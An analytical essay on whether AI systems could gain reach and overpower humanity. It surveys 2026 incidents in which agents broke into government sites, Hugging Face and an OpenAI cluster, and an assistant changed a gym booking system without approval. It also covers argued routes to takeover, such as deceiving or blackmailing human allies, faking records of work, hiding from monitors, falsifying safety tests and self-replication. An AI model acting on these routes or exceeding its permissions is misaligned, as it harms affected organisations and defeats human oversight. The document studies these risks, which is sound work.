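Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and agreed that Medicare's operator might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

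The Medicare incident shows that an agent can get into a government system while looking for answers, and that the system's owner may not find out for months, but it is weak evidence of exceptional hacking ability. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about a further hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such hacks, but it did not prevent this one.

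ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discusses a case from ordinary use in which a customer's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Its user had approved neither step. The harm was trivial, but it happened without a tester switching off the assistant's safeguards.

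### Whether newer models do more

Real incidents are a poor measure of progress because each involved different tasks, barriers and opportunities. AISI's controlled tests are a better measure. One simulates a 32-step attack on a network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, completed the whole attack in three out of ten attempts, and in six out of ten in a later test. With so few attempts, the improvement could be chance. Completing all 32 steps even once is more significant, because an early mistake can prevent every later step.

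Another AISI test examined whether models attacked simulated targets outside their assigned task. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3%. This is the clearest evidence that newer models attack targets outside their task more often, because both models faced a similar test and no real system was involved.

Anthropic's incidents suggest a different pattern, since the newest of its three models was the only one that stopped after it identified its target as real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. Still, newer models could be better at breaking into systems and, with suitable training, less likely to do it. Their ability seems to be rising at every leading company, but how they use it may depend a good deal on how each company trains them.

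None of the incidents required an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite Hugging Face as an example of agents getting around containment, but judge that automated research has not yet triggered an explosion. AI systems can therefore gain some reach on their own before an explosion happens. This is evidence against the view that humans will control AI systems' access until then. It is weaker evidence against the view that self-improvement is the greater danger, because agents that can break into dozens of servers today could presumably break into far more if they became much more capable.

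### Whether these were only testing accidents

Nearly all of these incidents happened in tests or training, often with safeguards off, and the known harm was small. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI's agents did not break out of their test environment. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

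This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from every chatbot, but it is less reassuring when large numbers of agents are running. If an agent attacked an outside system in one run out of 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 attacks in every million runs. Companies also use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes without the protections that customers get. AISI now treats agents with privileged access inside research organisations as a separate source of risk.

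People only partly contained the harm. Hugging Face caught its intruders and a maintainer rejected AISI's malicious code, but two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, and Medicare's operator may not have noticed anything either. The harm stayed small largely because the agents were looking for test answers or statistics. An agent with the same access that was trying to destroy data could have done much more harm.

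*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) takes a much more alarming view. Ajeya Cotra was one of the METR investigators but writes in a personal capacity. Before the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She was surprised by the scale of their cooperation, and by agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months.

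The jump in cooperation is real and worrying, but "more than halfway" is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. One reader of the essay suggests a simpler description, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. Another asks why OpenAI did not test the agents on fully isolated machines. Cotra's forecast also depends on agents hiding from human investigators for a long time. The Hugging Face agents tried to fool a scoring program, but she notes that they made little effort to fool people.

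### Cyber agents built for war

The agents in these incidents caused harm as a side effect. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that agents a government has built to attack the systems people depend on could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. They use "catastrophe" to mean enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end, so their claim is far weaker than a prediction of human extinction.

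AI tools could already help with every stage of a cyberattack in 2025, but Dubber and Lazar thought the main gap was the lack of a reliable system to combine the stages and pursue an objective without human direction. Agents have since narrowed that gap in the Hugging Face attack, where they divided up the work, kept going for days and broke into a real company, though they also got in one another's way.

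Governments might build these weapons to coerce an enemy by threatening to cut off its power, fuel or water. A small country that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states to field such agents before testing them properly. An agent could escape during development or keep attacking after its makers tried to stop it.

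Replication is the most important step in the argument. Unlike a rogue tank, software doesn't depend on fuel and ammunition that eventually run out. An agent that spread copies of itself across the internet, or split itself among many machines, could replace the parts that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might never be sure they had found every copy, and might have to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications to remove the agent.

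They answer three objections. One is that autonomous agents are too fragile, and they reply that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though neither could adapt to what it encountered. These outbreaks show that an attack can spread widely without much intelligence. But both ended and the world recovered, so they are weaker evidence for a threat that nobody can remove.

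The next objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving between computers. Dubber and Lazar list several breaches in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. This answers the objection well for copying, but running a large model also takes powerful hardware, whose owners have reason to notice when something else is using it.

They doubt that a treaty could prevent all this, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. They recommend defences that can detect and disable such agents, and manual controls for essential services. These precautions would be useful even if the agents never appeared.

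The argument therefore assumes that an agent could survive on stolen hardware. AISI has tested models on tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves to other computers, and the models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that a model that does well on these tasks may not be able to replicate under real conditions. The incidents of 2026 do not show whether an agent could survive on stolen hardware, because OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers throughout the attack, and much of their activity stopped when their test runs ended.

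Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model spread across many distant machines would be slow and hampered by unreliable connections, but they think a well-funded state could solve these engineering problems within a few years. They may be right, but the solutions partly conflict. A smaller model would be easier to hide and run on ordinary machines, but it would probably be worse than a larger one at finding new ways in as defenders closed the old ones. The larger model would need hardware that relatively few places have.

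## Whether human-level AI could overpower humanity through numbers and physical control

A few AI agents hiding on stolen hardware would be far from able to rule the world, but Holden Karnofsky argues that a very large number of them could, even if none was cleverer than a capable person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he asks the reader to imagine a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AI systems for the same reason.

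Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would want to overpower humanity and would cooperate to do it, and asks only whether they could win. If he is right, a takeover does not require AI far beyond human level. The danger would begin roughly when AI systems could do anything a person can do from a computer.

### How many copies there could be

The argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more compute than running it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies. The number of copies that could run for a year is:

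N = C ÷ (c × t)

Karnofsky assumes that training used 10^30 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run slightly more than 300 million copies for a year. That number equals about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people, within Karnofsky's range of 5–10%. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. If they never stopped working, each would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

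Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing only that figure to the central estimate would leave about 30 million copies. Karnofsky points out that using central estimates throughout would give more copies, because training would then need much more compute.

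If a human-level system takes less compute to train, its maker can run fewer copies on the machines that trained it. If training took only 10^27 FLOP and each copy still needed the same compute to run, the formula would give about 300,000 copies. Human-level AI that arrived early and needed little training compute would therefore start with far fewer copies, unless the company owned a lot of other hardware.

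AI companies do now own a lot of other hardware to serve customers. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla start from that hardware instead of from training. Like Chan and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's potential research workforce, theirs divides the company's daily tokens, about 19 trillion for GPT-5, by the tokens in a day's work. They estimate the tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people a known time, which gives between 800,000 and 8 million tokens a day.

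| Method | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Cold Takes: reuse the compute that trained a future human-level system | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI: OpenAI's tokens, at the speed of human thought | About 80 million |
| Epoch AI: OpenAI's tokens, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI: the two approaches combined | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to about 300 million) |
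| OpenAI's hardware divided by Karnofsky's running cost | About 1.2 million |
| OpenAI's hardware divided by the estimated compute of a human brain | About 100,000 |

Seven million AI "workers" is about one for every 700 people of working age. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so they could not have replaced 7 million people, whereas Karnofsky's copies could do any remote job.

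Computing capacity is growing quickly, however. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity the industry is building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Many of those agents would be less able than a person, and the agents would belong to competing companies. Karnofsky's number still looks too high for one company in the near future, but it is no longer implausible for the industry as a whole.

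### From copies to a safe base

A large population of AI systems is not much of a threat if people can switch it off, so Karnofsky next discusses how it could grow and become safe from shutdown.

The copies could earn money, for example from software or financial trading, and rent computers to run more copies. They could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. This research is self-improvement in the broad sense, because it applies the research feedback loop to the number of AI systems. Karnofsky's argument therefore relies partly on self-improvement, though it doesn't require superintelligence.

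How much the argument relies on AI systems doing research first depends on how many copies exist at the start. With 300 million copies, they might be able to skip the research and still rival a large country's workforce. With 7 million, they would need to multiply many times over. Buying enough hardware for that would be slow, so most of the growth would probably have to come from better software.

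For safety, Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or genuine promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property.
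- They could exploit security holes in a company's servers and create a false record of useful work while using the machines for themselves.
- If they already operated drones or other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government.

From a headquarters, human-level AIs could earn money, design weapons, build robots and break into other computers. Like the armed forces of some small countries, the headquarters might deter governments if attacking it became dangerous enough.

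Karnofsky doubts that keeping the number of human-level AI systems small would help much. If most of the world's computers were not running AI, a single escaped system could hack or rent some of them, run copies of itself there, and use the copies' earnings to pay for more.

Parts of this scenario look more plausible now than they did in 2022. OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters in 2026, and staff missed warnings for weeks. But those agents were not trying to keep control of the machines, and a secret headquarters would have to survive much longer while people searched for it.

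The argument also depends heavily on AI systems cooperating with one another. Karnofsky argues that different companies' systems would not keep one another in check if they sided together against people. That is true, but whether they would side together is the point in dispute. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents cooperated, most of them copies of one model, but some refused. If one in a million of the copies in Karnofsky's scenario reported the plan to a human, there would be 300 reports. However, copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case there could be none. Systems trained by different companies would be less likely to agree, and the companies could reward those that exposed the others.

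### Taking self-improvement out

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the science and technology blog Nintil, tests the argument under stricter assumptions. It assumes that AI cannot improve itself much, that advanced nanotechnology is impossible and that no AI can manipulate people better than the best human con artist. It also gives the AI the explicit goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so its motive is not in question.

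The essay then imagines a company the size of Google whose staff share thoughts instantly, remember everything and think 100 times faster than normal people. It concludes that this company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time. I don't think this version assumes self-improvement, but a system that thinks 100 times faster than people and plans much better is more than human-level.

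In one scenario from Nintil's essay, an AI uses a stolen identity to open a company and hires a chief of staff who never meets the "founder", supposedly a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. The company builds robots until its factory can run itself. Nintil notes that employees might wonder how so few people achieve so much, and that the factories would eventually need air defences. The essay concludes that without nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots.

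According to the essay, a powerful AI also probably couldn't hide by spreading itself across the internet, because of the hardware it would need. Reviewers objected that an AI could seize part of a data centre without the centre's owners noticing. One cited a simulation in which spreading the training of a large model across eight cities on three continents made it at most 3.5 times slower. Being scattered would therefore put an AI at a disadvantage, but perhaps not a crippling one.

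Developing new weapons would also take time. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Much of that time goes into factories, materials, testing and skills that people learn only by doing the work. A superintelligent system might need fewer tests because it could design better ones, but a human-level system would not have this advantage. Extra copies would speed up only the work that can be divided among them. The AI systems could avoid most of this delay by taking over existing weapons, so their reach matters more than their ability to invent new ones.

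Human allies might be unreliable too. Political leaders have usually won loyalty through personal presence and past success, while an unknown AI would have to rely more on money and threats. Governments can freeze bank accounts, and a human figurehead could change sides. A human-level AI could still recruit people, since many people have ruled through others without holding office, but its plot would have many chances to fail.

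### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In 2025 a team at RAND tried to work out in detail how an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove it wrong. Like Karnofsky, they asked whether an AI could succeed and not whether it would try. They examined three dangers:

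- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
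- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but the team could not rule it out. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone.

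Controlling physical systems depends on an AI's reach over infrastructure, and surviving without human maintainers largely does too. Neither strictly requires an AI to be more intelligent than people, although running a secret chemical industry for years might. The study's main weakness is that it considers only known dangers. This matters a lot for superintelligence, which might find new ones, but less for human-level AI, whose options should resemble ours.

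Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The study gives limited support for that judgement, because whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the team was sceptical of trying to quantify that likelihood.

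### Control without extinction

An AI that wanted power would not have to kill everyone to get it. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained the same kind of control over the whole world could keep it indefinitely. If it wanted humanity extinct, it could take centuries to bring that about and make people do much of the work. The difficulty of killing everyone at once is therefore little guide to the risk after a takeover, and permanent disempowerment would be terrible even if nobody died.

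This is a good reason not to treat the RAND study as an estimate of all permanent risk. But the comparison with 1940 leaves out the German army, which was already in the Netherlands and could occupy it. An AI without soldiers or robots would need some other way to enforce its orders. It would also have unlimited time only if it took over, not merely if humans lost control of it.

### Dependence on human workers

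The AI systems would also need people to keep them running. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that killing all humans in a society like ours would destroy the AI too. Its computers run on electricity from power stations that people operate. Some solar panels and hydroelectric plants might keep working for a while, but chips and cables eventually fail, and somebody has to make new ones.

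*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on extinction risk, argues that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed. It could use existing machines to build better robot factories or its own biotechnology, and dispense with people only when it no longer needed them. This answers the claim that dependence on humans would make AI permanently safe, but the AI would still need human help in the meantime, so it would have to hide its aims or already be strong enough to force people to work.

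The length of that period matters a great deal. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, suggests that robots building robots might produce the necessary infrastructure in about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. It says the infrastructure would probably need to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be difficult to hide. A year seems very short for a project of that size, at least for human-level AI.

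In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

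Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that the main limit on today's humanoid robots is their software, which is improving fast. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and he expects wear and repair costs to be a serious problem even after someone builds a good prototype. He cites Starship's delivery robots, simple wheeled boxes that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still have not.

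Cotra mentions production of around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If annual production doubled every year for ten years, and no robot ever broke, there would be roughly 20 million. That might be enough for Cotra, who thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but it is far fewer than the 100 million to a billion that Lee has in mind. Doubling production ten years in a row would also be an extraordinary achievement for any manufacturer.

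Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily AI could acquire industrial expertise. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the expertise exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have commercial reasons to train AI on that expertise, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by experiment. Her forecast therefore assumes large gains in general intelligence as well as more robots, so it is a poor fit for an argument in which AI stays at human level.

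Takeover might require much less than self-sufficiency. Cotra describes an AI population that relies on people wearing cameras and earpieces to do manual work under its direction. Lee agrees that this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, working in mines, in forests and on telephone lines around the world, and he hopes they would refuse. Workers that hard to replace would have considerable bargaining power, unless the AI could threaten them or had persuaded them that they were working for someone else.

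### Robots in large numbers

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that as robots become common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. The adversary might be a hostile state or a rogue AI that exploited a weakness many robots shared, much as one faulty file crashed computers running CrowdStrike's software.

Vermeer and colleagues' main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas storage tanks while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railways. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. They also think existing security practices could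 reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

Robots like these would help an AI attack long before they could help it survive alone. The paper's count of robots includes drones, autonomous vehicles and mobile machines, many of which could crash into a storage tank but could not repair a transformer or run a chip factory. So for some years, an AI might have enough physical reach to cause a catastrophe but still need people to survive. That dependence should deter an AI that plans to survive, but it would not stop an attacker that did not care about surviving, or one that only wanted to coerce a government.

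More dexterous robots would weaken this protection by bringing an AI closer to two of the four abilities on Vermeer's extinction list: control of physical systems and survival without human maintainers. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such robots and let them take over repair work. Vermeer and colleagues point out that there could then be too few people with the skills to restore damaged infrastructure when an attack had made it unsafe to rely on the robots.

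## How self-improvement and reach strengthen each other in takeoff scenarios

Robots that could repair power stations could also build data centres, which would help AI companies produce more capable systems. Those systems could then design better robots. Reach and self-improvement can strengthen each other in this way, and the most detailed takeoff scenarios rely on both. The scenarios differ mainly in the order of events, which affects what people would notice first and how long they would have to intervene.

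### How greater ability widens reach

A more capable system can take more access for itself, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed on a small scale. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a much stronger version of this claim. It lists six abilities that would help an AI gain power: making itself more intelligent, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Bostrom argues that a system that excelled at making itself more intelligent could use that ability to acquire the other five.

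Self-improvement would probably extend an AI's reach over computers well before its reach over armies or ministries. An AI can practise hacking with quick, clear feedback, but it can't test a plan for winning over a government in the same way.

An AI can also gain reach by being so useful that people grant it. AI companies have already granted AI systems considerable reach in their own work. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that OpenAI uses agents that run code to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. The companies evidently didn't wait for reliable systems before giving them important jobs, since AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Banks and power companies may be more cautious, because a laboratory can discard a failed experiment more easily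 than a bank can recover a payment.

### How reach feeds improvement

If customers trust an AI system with more of their work, its developer earns more money and can buy more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback loop in their models because it could ease the bottlenecks in AI research. The loop weakens the compute objection to an intelligence explosion, which is based on the assumption that a laboratory's hardware is fixed. Wide deployment could also supply data that a laboratory can't generate by itself. For example, a system that ran thousands of biology experiments for customers could learn from the results, in a field where feedback is otherwise slow and expensive.

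AI systems could also help make the hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three loops and estimates the chance that each would sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| Loop | What AI systems would need to affect | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A laboratory's code, data and experiments | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip design and manufacturing methods | About 65% |
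| Chip production | Factories, construction and supply chains | About 80% |

These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, so the exact numbers matter little. But the loop that Forethought considers most likely to keep accelerating is also the one that needs the widest reach. It would plausibly keep accelerating because building a second chip factory requires no new ideas, so it doesn't get harder the way research does. This loop is also likely to be the slowest, since factories take years to build. A software explosion might therefore fade after some months and still leave behind systems capable enough to start a longer industrial one.

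In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how such loops combine. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research everywhere. But new ideas also get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh this difficulty.

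Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when they feed each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that every 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.3% in hardware, and that every 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.8% in hardware and 0.3% in software. With either loop alone, successive gains would be 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on. But if both improve by 1%, the next gain is 1.1% in each, then 1.21%.

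Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. Ord warns against taking this kind of infinite endpoint literally. The 5% figure is more interesting because companies could plausibly automate that much without connecting AI to anything that looked dangerous.

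Six years may also be too short. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the assumption in standard growth models that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks and combine the results, which presumably gets harder with millions of them. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, so it gives more reason to expect delay than safety.

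World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain account of this research, gives the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Many ordinary investments do that at first, but the return on AI would hold up as spending grew, because AI could replace the workers who would otherwise become scarce.

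For economic growth, machines that can build more machines may matter more than machines that do research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if nobody automated research. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not cause it alone. This finding is good evidence that an industrial transformation depends on physical reach, but weaker evidence about danger, because a laboratory could produce a system able to disable power grids before the economy had grown at all.

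Nobody knows how strong the economic loop will be. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with the view that world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. Potlogea and Ho's own model produces growth surges more easily than they expected, though they recommend only moderate optimism. Because forecasts differ this much, any precise date for an industrial explosion deserves very little confidence.

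### The AI laboratory as infrastructure

An AI system with permissions inside the company building its successor might be able to have a large effect on the future, even without access to banks or power grids.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what a system with harmful goals could do with such permissions. It could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the data it generates for training other models, falsify the results of safety experiments, or put bugs in the code. If the company used it to check other models' behaviour, it could fail to report what it found. It could also run secret research on machines meant for other experiments, or tamper with the company's servers so subtly that the developers did not know what code was running on them. The paper compares this tampering to Stuxnet, a malicious program that concealed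 its code from Iranian scientists.

A flaw in one model could pass to its successors, and from them to every organisation that used them. Narrow access to a laboratory could therefore have very wide effects, after a delay, even though a training cluster doesn't look critical in the usual sense, because the public would hardly notice if it stopped for a day.

The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters in 2026, so the misuse of a lab's machines is no longer hypothetical. But none of the incidents described earlier involved an attempt to shape a successor. An AI that tried to give its successor a particular goal would also face the problem Salib describes, because nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Falsifying a safety test looks much easier and could be enough to get a dangerous model released.

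Clymer and colleagues propose that the risk becomes serious once agents have automated most of a laboratory's research. They define this as the point where losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the researchers and engineers. Some laboratories may be close to this point. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey imply that losing AI would reduce technical workers' output by 29% to 50%. The less reliable fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff would imply a 75% reduction.

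Experts disagree about how much any of this should worry people. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre. Some observers see automating AI research as a threat to people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The mundane view fits most of what the agents do, since people still assign the work. It fits less well with agents that disguise their actions, as some in the Hugging Face attack did, because ordinary programming tools don't try to hide what they do.

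A system might also escape and take its research ability with it. Clymer and colleagues warn that leaked systems could keep improving for months or years before they became extremely dangerous. AI might never cross their threshold for this risk, which requires that agents be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. That is a strange definition of "little compute", because an escaped agent is unlikely to get anywhere near that much. An AI could cross the threshold and still be unable to improve much on stolen machines.

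### Three orders of events

Self-improvement comes first in Bostrom's scenario. Researchers build a "seed AI" that at first depends on them to improve it. Eventually it becomes better at designing AI than they are, improves itself rapidly and acquires the other abilities on his list. It then pretends to cooperate and hides its abilities while it looks for a way out of its confinement. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom imagines tiny factories, already spread across the world, that all begin producing weapons at the same moment. The AI might instead take over existing weapons, he writes, or manipulate politics and financial markets.

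This scenario would fail if self-improvement levelled off early, if people discovered the plan during the secret phase, or if the AI couldn't turn its plans into physical force. The secret phase seems most likely to fail, because the AI starts with very little reach and has to gain a great deal without alerting anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lasted about a week before OpenAI began to contain them. They were far less able than Bostrom's AI, but they started with more access.

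*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, sets its intelligence explosion inside OpenBrain, a large fictional company that uses each generation of AI to develop the next. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times as fast as people and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. With more compute for experiments, they would progress even faster. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them and intends to make its successor loyal to itself.

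A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to continue. In one ending it does, largely because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its aims. The successor wins the government's trust, and officials who fear China let it direct the construction of robot factories in special economic zones. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee decides to slow down, and the company returns to systems whose reasoning people can read, then builds successors that do what their overseers want.

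AI systems gain enormous reach over the economy and the government in both endings. The endings differ because of a decision people make while Agent-4 still has little influence outside one company. On this account, limiting the AI's reach in 2028 would be useful, but people would have lost their best opportunity the year before. The scenario would also fail if research accelerated less or robot factories took longer to build. Lee's doubts about robots are especially relevant here, because within about three years the AI needs an industrial base that can survive without people.

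In a third scenario, wide deployment comes before rapid improvement. Companies and governments connect fairly ordinary AI systems to payments, power grids, logistics and weapons. The danger would then come from updates, because a company that has authorised a model to make payments may not reconsider that decision every time the provider improves the model. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a far more capable system could inherit thousands of permissions that people had granted to a weaker one. The provider would install the new system itself, much as CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers, so the system wouldn't have to hack anything.

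Organisations could prevent this by treating an improved model as a new system that had to qualify for its permissions again. Using models from several providers would also help, as long as those models didn't fail in the same way or cooperate with each other. This order gives people more experience of small failures before the large ones, an advantage over Bostrom's order. But it also gives them more time to become dependent on the systems, and Knight's history shows that experience doesn't always lead people to fix the underlying problem.

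Bostrom's order now looks the least likely of the three, because AI systems have already gained considerable reach, some of it without permission, and no intelligence explosion has begun. The other two are happening side by side, as Anthropic automates a growing share of its research and payment companies let agents make purchases. This makes it hard to rely on a single obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk only from the routes that depend on it, so people also have to look for alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

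### Whether a small project could outrun the world economy

Bostrom's scenario is most plausible if one project can get far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself from insignificance to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

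Yudkowsky argued partly from evolution that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, since human brains are quite similar to those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon. He also compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction died out. When the number rose to 1.0006, the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. An AI project could similarly look unremarkable until its improvements began to sustain themselves.

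Hanson noted that the world economy took roughly a quarter of a million years to double under foraging, about a thousand years under farming and about 15 years under industry. He thought AI might bring another such speed-up, with the economy doubling in months or even weeks. But he expected the growth to be spread across many organisations that traded with and copied one another. To test Yudkowsky's view, he imagined a company called UberTool that claimed its tools were so good at improving its other tools that it would soon outgrow the rest of the world. An investor would want to know why this company could do without everyone else's inventions when no other company can.

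Whether an AI needs reach before it can improve itself depends on what makes a system intelligent. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, one team might find them all and leave everyone else behind, so its AI could improve first and gain reach afterwards. If it depends on thousands of small improvements and a vast stock of knowledge, as in Hanson's, no isolated team could produce enough of them, so an AI would need reach into the wider economy in order to improve.

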